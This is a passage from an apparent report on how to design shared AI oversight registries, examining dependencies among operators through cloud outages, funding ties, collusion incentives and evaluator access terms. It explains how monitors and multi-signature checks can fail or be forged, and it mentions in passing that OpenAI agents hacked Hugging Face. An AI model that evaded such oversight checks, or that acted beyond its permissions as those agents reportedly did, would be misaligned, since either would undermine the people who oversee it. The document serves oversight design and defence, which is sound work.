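| Cloud provider Q | 2, 6 | No | No |
| Foundation F | 3, 4 | No | No |
| Country Y | 2, 7 | No | No |
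| Fees from AI developers | 6, 7 | No | No |

The registry's cause count is one because of model M, whose users can meet the threshold on their own.

An outage at P stops four operators from signing, because P hosts their signing software. The remaining three are two signatures short, so the registry stops until P recovers. A law or court order in country X that forbids organisations there to publish evaluations could have the same effect.

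Neither P nor X can get a forged entry accepted alone, because each reaches four operators, one short of the five needed. But either could get two versions of an entry accepted, because that takes only three operators who sign both. An intruder who controlled the signing software at P could send one version of an evaluation to operator 2 and another to operator 5, then add four signatures to each, giving each version five. A defect in M would not allow this, because a misleading review tool does not give anyone control of an operator's signature. The designer therefore has to consider what kind of failure a cause can produce as well as how many operators it reaches.

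If the operators solved the problem with M and no other entry in the table changed, the cause count would rise only to two. An intruder at P would need just one more operator, which a mistake at the university would provide. P and Q together reach six operators, as do countries X and Y.

The table also shows how little some operators add. Operators 3 and 4 share a country, a cloud provider and a funder, and differ only in the AI model they use. Foundation F looks minor because it reaches only these two operators, which P and X already reach. Having a different foundation fund operator 4 would be sensible for other reasons, but it would not change the count.

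The result also depends on how far upstream the designer traces dependencies. If provider Q turned out to rent its machines from P, then P would reach six operators and could forge entries alone. The hidden database undermined He and Yu's two reviewers in the same way.

The table is missing an important column for where each operator gets its evidence. If all seven review the same test logs from a single evaluator, those logs are a cause shared by all of them. The count would then be one even if every operator used a different model, in a different country, on a different cloud.

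### What the count leaves out

He and Yu acknowledge that the cause count cannot account for a dependency nobody has recorded, or for an operator that gives false information about its sources. They recommend treating any unknown dependency as shared. In the example registry, an operator that refused to name its review model would count as a user of M. This is a sensible default, and it gives operators a reason to disclose. But if most operators refuse, the count will fall to one whatever they use, and it will no longer help the designer tell a good arrangement from a bad one.

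A full list of shared causes is also useful to an attacker. Malkhi and Reiter point out that revealing which failures a system can survive also reveals which it cannot. They describe a design in which users of the data do not need to know the list, but it requires at least 5f servers, and they say it obscures the weak points without formally hiding them. A registry that answers to the public still has good reason to publish its operators' dependencies, but if its cause count is one, it should fix that first.

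He and Yu's tests show how much it matters which causes are counted. They simulated three reviewers, two of whom had to approve, and corrupted one source of evidence. When all three reviewers relied on that source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe proposals if they used the same AI model and 96.8% if they used three different ones. When they used the same model but had separate sources, the figure was 6.7%. He and Yu left failures of the model itself off the list of causes for this comparison, so it doesn't show that separate models are unnecessary. Adding those failures would reduce the count for the same-model reviewers with separate sources from two to one.

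The simulated reviewers were also random draws with error rates that He and Yu had set in advance, not AI models. The experiment therefore checks that the software matches the mathematics, but it is not evidence about how often real reviewers repeat an error in their sources. He and Yu wrote 120 tasks to test that but had not yet run them on real models. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. One monitoring feed wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while two others show that three queries are running. The task tests whether reviewers who see only the faulty feed approve the deletion, and whether reviewers with the accurate feeds outvote them.

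The exact count becomes very hard to compute as the number of operators and causes grows, but this hardly matters for a registry. The example has eight shared causes, so a designer can check the 28 pairs by hand.

A more serious limitation is that a cause can reach an operator without making it fail. The count treats M as a danger to five operators however carefully their staff check its findings. It also ignores how often each cause goes wrong. In the earlier example, M overlooked a serious defect in one evaluation out of 200, so a registry with a cause count of one could accept an unsound evaluation that often. A second registry might have a count of two, with one particular pair of causes able to produce a false acceptance. If each of those causes independently goes wrong in one evaluation out of ten, both do so in one out of 100, and this registry could fail twice as often as the first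 despite its higher count.

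## Checking who owns, pays and governs each operator

The cause count starts from a list of what the operators share. Operators with different names, offices and boards can still have the same owner, funder or government. In 2022 a thief met a threshold of five signatures out of nine by breaking into a single company.

### The Ronin bridge theft

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared ledger of payments, that Sky Mavis built for players of its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released funds once five of nine validators had signed a withdrawal. Like the operators of a registry, the validators were supposed to sign only what was genuine. On 23 March 2022, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), an attacker with five validator keys forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar.

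Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation of the game's community, ran another. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked Axie DAO to help offer them free transactions, so Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. The following March the attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, got into the company's systems, and used both the four keys and the old permission.

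Before November 2021, an attacker inside Sky Mavis would have been one signature short, so the cause count was two. The favour from Axie DAO lowered it to one, but the public list of validators did not change. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows, so nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators. Sky Mavis immediately raised the threshold from five to eight and planned to have 21 validators within three months. That diagnosis seems incomplete, because extra validators would not have helped if Sky Mavis had run them itself or left the threshold at five, and a threshold of six would have stopped this attack with the existing nine validators. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the ledger, accepting weaker protection against forgery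 to avoid stoppages. That trade would have been more reasonable if nine separate parties had run the validators.

A single favour between operators could put the seven-operator registry in the same position. Operators 1, 3, 4 and 6 are all in country X. Suppose the university, operator 5, is short of staff one month, lets operator 1 sign routine entries for it, and then forgets to withdraw the permission. The government of X could then obtain five signatures by order. A designer should therefore ask every operator who else can produce its signature, and should also inspect the permissions in the signing software, since a permission may still work after both parties consider the arrangement finished.

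### Ties that separate names hide

| Tie between operators | Where to look | What the controlling party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner, or same right to appoint the board | Company registers, articles of association | Decide every vote |
| Delegated keys | Permission lists in the signing software | Sign without the operator's knowledge |
| Same main funder | Annual accounts, grant agreements | Threaten to withdraw the money |
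| Staff from the audited company, or hoping to join it | Employment histories, shareholdings | Reward leniency later |
| Same government | Place of registration, location of staff and keys | Order, forbid or punish a signature |

Nonprofits have no shareholders, so the designer has to look at who appoints the board and who pays. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, which rules on the company's decisions to remove or keep content. Meta also chose many of the Board's first members, although the Board now recruits its own. A founding member maintains in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026) that the money has not compromised the Board's independence, and points out that its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but still calls the funding a vulnerability. An operator can easily survive losing a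 funder that supplies a tenth of its budget, but a sole funder has power over it even without using that power, because the operator would lose its whole budget if the funder left.

A government can have legal reach over an operator without owning or funding it, so this influence is easy to overlook. Just Security recounts that the US Department of Defense classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in 2026, in a dispute that followed the company's resistance to some military uses of its models. Some commentators saw the classification as retaliation. An evaluator in the same country could come under similar pressure. This is a reason to count country X as a cause in the example registry even if its courts are fair, and to ask where an operator's key holders live as well as where it is registered.

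### When the audited party chooses and pays

Operators with separate owners can still be biased in the same direction if they compete for the same clients. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

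*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, the study was the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233, chosen at random, had a new one with four parts.

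The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the pollution readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

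Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the repeat measurement showed it was above. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

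The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants typically differ), and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut theirs the most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Inspecting such a firm's owners, staff or past conduct would not have shown which of its reports to trust, so a designer choosing operators also has to look at the terms of each engagement.

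Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. A plant could offset higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would deter auditors less if they still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next client. They also caution that the results may not hold in other sectors.

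The repeat reading is the hardest part to copy in AI oversight. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments. A registry can repeat its measurements in much the same way, but it can't repeat its safety judgments that way, so paying for accuracy might improve only the measurements.

### The rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies are the standard example of several approved bodies all erring in the same direction. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recounts how banks bundled loans together before the financial crisis and paid agencies to certify the bundles as AAA, the safest grade. The agencies had government approval, but if one hesitated, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would have lost its share of a booming market immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings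 was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that fit this account. The first found that, within one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex loan bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

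The damage does not even require lenient agencies, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each auditor honestly but mistakenly passes a bad model one time in ten, and that their errors are fully independent. If a regulator assigns two auditors and both must approve, a bad model gets through once in 100 cases. Now let the developer consult ten auditors privately and publish any two approvals. The chance that at least two of the ten make the mistake is

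1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

The same two-approval rule now fails in 26 cases out of 100, and adding more auditors makes it fail more often. Independent errors protect the public only if the developer cannot choose among the audit results. Either somebody else has to assign the auditors, or the rule has to count every audit the developer commissions, including unfavorable ones.

### Who pays AI evaluators

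By late 2026, most of the best-known AI evaluators avoided direct payment for their verdicts but had other ties to the companies they examined.

METR, a US nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses their models heavily for free. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, earlier described a looser rule, under which METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

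Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, does accept donations from developers' employees. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their staff. In 2025 Anthropic employees gave 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, all without conditions, and the companies gave nothing. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest. The donors cannot dictate findings, and an employee who pays for outside scrutiny may well want it to be tough. Still, more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people whose wealth may depend heavily on two of the companies it evaluates, and that revenue could drop suddenly if those companies lost value.

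Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has funding and contracts from large AI companies such as Google. By its launch, AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, including some from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

These lists already show shared funders. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives to both METR and AVERI. The UK government's science department supports Epoch AI, and METR has received money from the AI Security Institute, which is part of that department. Neither link looks strong enough to give a funder control over any of them. But if all three organisations joined one registry, its designer would have to find out how much of each budget came from these sources,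 because the lists give only names.

Operators can also be linked to AI companies through their staff. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI. Such links are hard to avoid because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that people who leave an AI company often keep shares that they cannot sell for some time. Later job offers from AI companies are also a risk.

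Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR could meet part of this objection by keeping the people concerned off particular assessments. Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to meet, and it applies to any evaluator without a legal right of entry.

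### Access, editorial control and the OpenAI dismissals

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs the company's permission to see its unreleased models and internal records. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say if they hope to be invited back. If several operators depend on the same company for access, that company is a common influence on all of them.

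Evaluators' terms of access vary widely. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask only for limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model design (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR may also say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agreed. METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers of access. In the bottom tier, SecureBio and others conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). A registry that gave METR's and SecureBio's signatures on an Anthropic model equal weight would ignore Anthropic's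 power to block publication of SecureBio's review.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. In many cases OpenAI approves the researchers and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than a judge.

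OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI began it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

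Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some findings, since a detailed description of a weakness can help an attacker. A column in Financial Express suggests a workable division in which the company may correct facts and identify dangerous details, but an independent reviewer decides what to withhold. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and any serious disagreement.

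Evaluators also rely on employees to explain what the records mean, and the company controls their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the safety groups METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove.

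OpenAI rejected their account. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo it released, OpenAI said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the researchers' parting recommendations, which included keeping its commitment to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

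The public evidence does not settle who is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. For a designer of shared oversight, that request is more useful than the dispute itself. Without such rules, employees may stay silent to be safe, even if nobody meant to punish candour. Every operator that relies on those employees would then lose the same evidence at once.

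### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

One response to these conflicts is to let the state license evaluators. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described such a scheme in 2023, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom has since promoted a similar one. The government sets safety outcomes, private verifiers compete to check them, and a verifier that fails to secure those outcomes can lose its licence. Developers that opt in get some protection from liability. California's new class of verification organisations is similar.

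The case for it is that private firms can hire scarce specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency can, and that competition should reward whoever develops better tests. Freedman adds that separate technical bodies would shield the facts from politics. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology gives a reason to keep participation voluntary. He says organisations that are assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

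Scholl thinks competition would favour lenient verifiers, because their customers are the developers, who want approval quickly and cheaply. Buyers of AI products might not insist on strict checks either, since much of the harm could fall on other people. The threat of losing a licence is weak if governments are reluctant to close any of the few suppliers, as they are with the large accounting firms. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that was the reason for using private verifiers.

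The Gujarat experiment suggests an answer to that dilemma. Auditors there did not compete for clients, but in the second year they earned more for greater accuracy. More firms volunteered than the programme needed, so being assigned clients did not drive them away. Verifiers could similarly compete for accuracy bonuses or a larger share of future assignments. This answers Scholl only where somebody can check accuracy, so it works better for test results than for predictions about rare disasters, which may take years to prove wrong.

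A second answer is to divide the work between public bodies and private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared how nine industries organise audits and found that public bodies tend to take more control where risks are severe and the information is sensitive. They did not measure which systems work best. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms, under public supervision, run tests that don't need this access and audit management and security. They also estimate that a public body might need hundreds of staff.

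Koivula and Tlaie would keep private assessors but have a common fund choose and pay them. AI companies would contribute to the fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for each large company at 2025 levels. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment.

A common fund removes one shared cause and creates another. If it paid all seven operators in the example registry, whoever ran it could affect all seven, and the cause count would be one. Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent nonprofit administrator with input from industry and civil society. Fixing payments several years in advance, by a formula that does not depend on what the operators find, would also help. The administrator could still cause a stoppage by going bankrupt, but it would have little ability to buy a false acceptance.

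### What makes collusion easier

The Gujarat auditors could all have been lenient without ever meeting one another. Collusion adds deliberate coordination, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help it last. Collusion is easier when a few parties deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do, when the gains are large, and when newcomers cannot easily enter. The colluding parties also need a way to punish a member that breaks the agreement, and outside monitoring has to be weak.

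An oversight registry meets several of these conditions by design. It has few operators, they work together for years, they can see each other's signatures, and licensing keeps newcomers out. The shortage of qualified evaluators makes entry even harder.

A high threshold helps because more people have to keep the secret. Suppose each conspirator has a 10% chance of confessing in any year, independently of the others. Five operators would then have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping the secret for a year, compared with 73% for the three operators who could get two versions of an entry accepted. If each conspirator's chance of confessing rose to 30%, the five would have only a 17% chance of keeping it.

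### What deters it

Leniency programmes are meant to raise that chance. Competition authorities offer full immunity to the first member of a cartel (a group of firms that secretly fix prices or share out markets) to report it, and smaller reductions to those who follow, so each member has a reason to confess first. The truck manufacturer MAN revealed a long-running price cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the Commission fined the other manufacturers €2.93 billion, with reductions for those that cooperated.

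Immunity does little to encourage conspirators to confess unless they face a penalty they want to avoid. A fine deters a conspirator only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine of $745,000 deters only conspiracies that would gain the conspirator less than $74,500. A fine large enough to deter could bankrupt an evaluator the size of AVERI, so exclusion from the registry and personal bans may be more practical. In one Australian case that Idowu and colleagues describe, the former chief executives of two waste companies that had agreed on prices were banned from managing corporations for five years. A registry will hesitate to exclude operators it can't replace, so the threat of exclusion depends on having trained reserves.

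Protected reporting lets individuals disclose wrongdoing that their employers would never admit. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to provide safe channels for people who report breaches of EU law and to protect them from retaliation. Some American programmes also pay informants a share of the fines. For AI oversight, protection has to cover staff at developers as well as operators, given what the OpenAI researchers allege. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions on companies that retaliate.

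Agencies rotate staff to break up long relationships, so that inspectors do not adopt the outlook of the industry they inspect. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors that work with a single AI company. Rotation alone can fail, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because the next auditor also needed clients. Rotation also requires more qualified evaluators, who are already scarce.

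Another way to discourage collusion comes from auctions, where sealed bids let a cartel member undercut its partners before they can react. Operators could likewise submit sealed judgments, which the registry would open together. This would stop them from copying one another and let a conspirator break an agreement without the others knowing until the vote was over. The signatures would still show afterwards who had kept to the agreement. Permanent secrecy would prevent conspirators from checking on one another, but it would also prevent the public from holding operators to account for their votes, which seems too great a loss for an oversight registry.

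### How far cartel law carries over

Cartel law covers agreements between separate firms, and American and European competition law generally treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one firm. Leniency programmes, which offer immunity to cartel members who confess, therefore don't help if one owner controls five operators, and the registry has to find the owner by checking control directly. These programmes also don't help when operators favour the same clients without any agreement to confess to.

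Collusion among operators is also harder to detect than bid rigging. Competition authorities can compare bids across thousands of contracts and look for patterns that honest competition rarely produces. A registry may have only a few dozen entries, and unanimous approval could result from either collusion or sound judgment. Random repeat tests, as in Gujarat, give better evidence than voting patterns.

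A rule against contact between operators would not work. Competing bidders have little reason to discuss their prices, but operators often need to discuss a puzzling result or warn one another about a flawed test. The certificate that bidders sign in procurement would transfer well. It states that they set their price without consulting competitors, which makes it easier to prosecute them if they lied. An operator could certify that it recorded its own judgment before discussing the case with other operators, and disclose any contact with the developer about the result.

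The example registry also spans three countries. An operator that confesses in country X may get immunity there but still face penalties in Y and Z, which weakens its reason to come forward. The authorities would have to agree on immunity before any operator had something to confess.

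## Checking for shared cloud providers, software and evidence

Seven operators with separate owners, funders and governments could still stop working at the same time, because otherwise unrelated organisations rent computers from the same few companies, install the same software and read the same documents. Company registers and accounts don't list these shared dependencies, so a designer has to ask the operators' engineers and analysts about them.

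### The AWS outage of October 2025

A failure in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, the failure began in a system that had spare copies so that it could survive faults.

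That system maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a list of the machines that should answer at the address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. AWS ran the copies in three separate groups of data centres, "redundantly and fully independently". They failed together in four steps:

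1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays and fell far behind.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists. Another Enactor applied one of the latest and began deleting lists that were much older.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, wrote its old list over the new one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old list, although it was now the one in force. The address no longer led to any machine, and no Enactor could repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

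The three copies failed through the one record that all of them could change, although none of them had crashed. A registry would risk the same kind of accident if its seven operators each ran their own signing software but all wrote to a single database.

Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected within about 15 minutes. Knock-on effects caused the remaining 12 hours or so of disruption. The system that starts new virtual machines also needed DynamoDB, and it collapsed under the backlog when the database returned. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Many of the new machines that did start had no network connection at first, and automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service.

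The outage hit largely unrelated organisations. Castanet's *Amazon cloud outage disrupts Snapchat, Robinhood and many other online services* mentions the messaging app Signal, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the broker Robinhood. The British government's main website, its tax authority and Lloyds Banking Group also had problems, according to Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*.

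During the Virginia outage, customers in every AWS region who used the company's standard user accounts could not run queries in Redshift, its data-analysis service, for about an hour and a half. A defect made Redshift look up each user's permissions in Northern Virginia. An operator that hosts its copy of the registry in Frankfurt might therefore depend on Virginia without knowing it. But virtual machines that were already running stayed up, so an operator with simple software might not have noticed the outage. In a list of shared causes, "uses AWS" is therefore too vague. The designer needs to know which services and regions each operator relies on, including the ones its staff use to log in.

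The failure of AWS's support centre illustrates the difference between silent and Byzantine operators. The centre switched to another region as planned, and it was designed to keep working if a subsystem holding account data did not respond. Instead, the subsystem returned invalid data, and the centre locked out legitimate customers.

### A longer outage, and how often to expect one

Microsoft had an even longer failure on 12 and 13 November 2026, lasting almost 24 hours according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A defect had entered the software of Microsoft's network gateways in July and had no effect for more than three months. Then extra traffic from the meeting service Teams reached the gateways at the busiest time of the American day, while some servers were out of use. As servers froze, the system sent their work to the others,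 and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding.

The victims included public bodies of the kind that might run an oversight registry. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists Australia's spy agency and federal police, the Japanese government's information systems, the Supreme Court of the Philippines, and governments and universities in Canada. Most of them lost email. If the seven operators of the example registry sent one another draft entries by Microsoft email, Microsoft would be a shared cause that the table's cloud column does not show. It would affect even operator 5, the university, which runs its own servers.

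Outages of this kind are common. Control Plane, a company that tracks them, counted 18 major ones at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). That is about one every two and a half weeks. Many affect a single region, so any one operator will experience far fewer. The three Control Plane recorded at Azure lasted between 12 and 22 hours.

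A day's delay matters little for an evaluation that took a month. Accident warnings have a lower threshold of three, so operators 2, 5 and 6 could publish one while provider P was down, but only if all three signed.

### A market with three large providers

Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Alibaba and Oracle with 4% each, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

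With shares like these, operators can cluster by accident. If seven operators choose their providers independently, and each picks AWS, Microsoft or Google with a probability equal to that provider's market share, there is about a 46% chance that one of the three will host at least three operators, which is enough to stop a five-of-seven registry. Market share measures spending, which is only a rough guide to how many customers a provider has, but a designer still cannot rely on separate decisions to spread operators out.

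Rival banks had no reason to coordinate their hosting either. On 20 October 2026 a power failure in one zone of Google's London region disrupted the payment company Revolut, and customers of Lloyds and HSBC reported trouble the same morning. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that the video system for remote court hearings across England and Wales also failed.

The largest providers also have a financial interest in the companies under oversight. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Some developers now sell cloud services themselves. Haranas puts SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, at 3% of the market and Anthropic at 2%. An operator could therefore store its draft findings on machines that belong to the company it is reviewing, or to one of that company's main investors. This is a problem even if the providers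 never read their customers' files, because an operator should not have to worry about how its cloud provider will react to a finding against a developer.

### Where the signing key is

An outage at a provider can only stop operators from signing. An intruder who takes over the provider, or a government that gives it orders, may be able to sign for them. Whether they can depends mostly on where each operator keeps its signing key.

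| Where the operator keeps its key | If the provider has an outage | If someone else controls the provider |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud, where hosted software can use it | The operator cannot sign | They can sign in the operator's name |
| On a device in its office, but staff read entries through hosted software | The operator cannot sign until it gets the entry another way | They can show staff one entry and have them sign another |
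| On a device in its office, and staff check the entry on a separate machine | The operator can sign if the entry arrives by another route | They can only delay the operator |
| In the cloud at two providers | The operator can sign through the other provider | Either provider is enough to sign in the operator's name |

Cloud companies sell special hardware that stores keys so that nobody can copy them. This protection is limited, because an intruder who controls the operator's account can use the hardware to sign without copying the key.

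The last row of the table covers a mistake that operators could make while guarding against outages. After a bad outage at provider P in the example registry, its four customers might reasonably back up everything, including their keys, at provider Q, which already hosts operators 2 and 6. Q would then hold the keys of six operators, and an attacker who broke into Q could forge any entry. Before the change, breaking into any one provider would not have been enough. The operators should back up only the record at Q, not their keys.

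Moving the keys into the operators' offices would prevent a failure at P from producing four signatures on two versions of an entry. The same number of operators would still depend on P, and a failure there could still stop the registry. Moving the keys is cheaper than moving operators to other providers, and it probably does more to prevent false acceptance.

### The same program at every operator

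An operator that runs its own servers is still exposed to faults in the software on them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks that used the software went down at the same time, according to TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026*.

The developers of Ethereum, a blockchain on which many validators confirm payments, have tried harder than most to avoid this. Several teams write separate programs, called clients, from one specification, and each validator chooses which to run. A block of payments becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the currency deposited as security have confirmed it, a threshold close to the five-of-seven rule.

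On 4 December 2025, a bug in one client, Prysm, tested that policy. Certain messages about an earlier state of the ledger made Prysm redo a lot of old work, and nearly every machine running it ran out of capacity. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, reported that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and that participation fell as low as 75% of validators. Ethereum kept working because participation stayed above two-thirds. If more than a third of validators had been running Prysm, blocks would have stopped becoming final. A different bug, in a client run by more than two-thirds of validators, could have made an invalid block final.

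Programs written by separate teams can still share a weakness. In May 2023, similar messages overloaded two Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku, whose teams had worked from the same specification and had not prepared for the same awkward case. Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks for about 25 minutes on one day and more than an hour on the next.

This kind of diversity is expensive for a registry with seven operators. Suppose four operators run one program and three run another. No single bug can then make five operators accept a forged entry, but a crash in either program takes at least three operators offline, which stops the registry. To survive a crash in any one program, the registry would need four programs, each run by no more than two operators. A small registry probably can't afford four. Two would be a reasonable compromise, because operators would notice a crash much sooner than a silent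 flaw like the arithmetic error in the 1F916 Protocol Project's code.

### Common tests and testing tools

AI evaluators also share software. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source toolkit for testing AI models, and METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI have since adopted it. Such a toolkit sends questions to the model, gives it tools such as a command line, records what it does and scores its answers. If the scoring code misreads a certain format, every evaluator that uses it will report the same wrong number, and repeating the test with the same toolkit will seem to confirm the result.

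Sharing a toolkit lets evaluators compare results and rerun one another's tests, and a widely used program has more people looking for its bugs than one used by a single team. Seven private toolkits would probably contain more errors in total than one shared toolkit, though the errors would differ between them. It seems best to let operators share the toolkit and have at least one of them score a sample of the answers by hand or with its own code.

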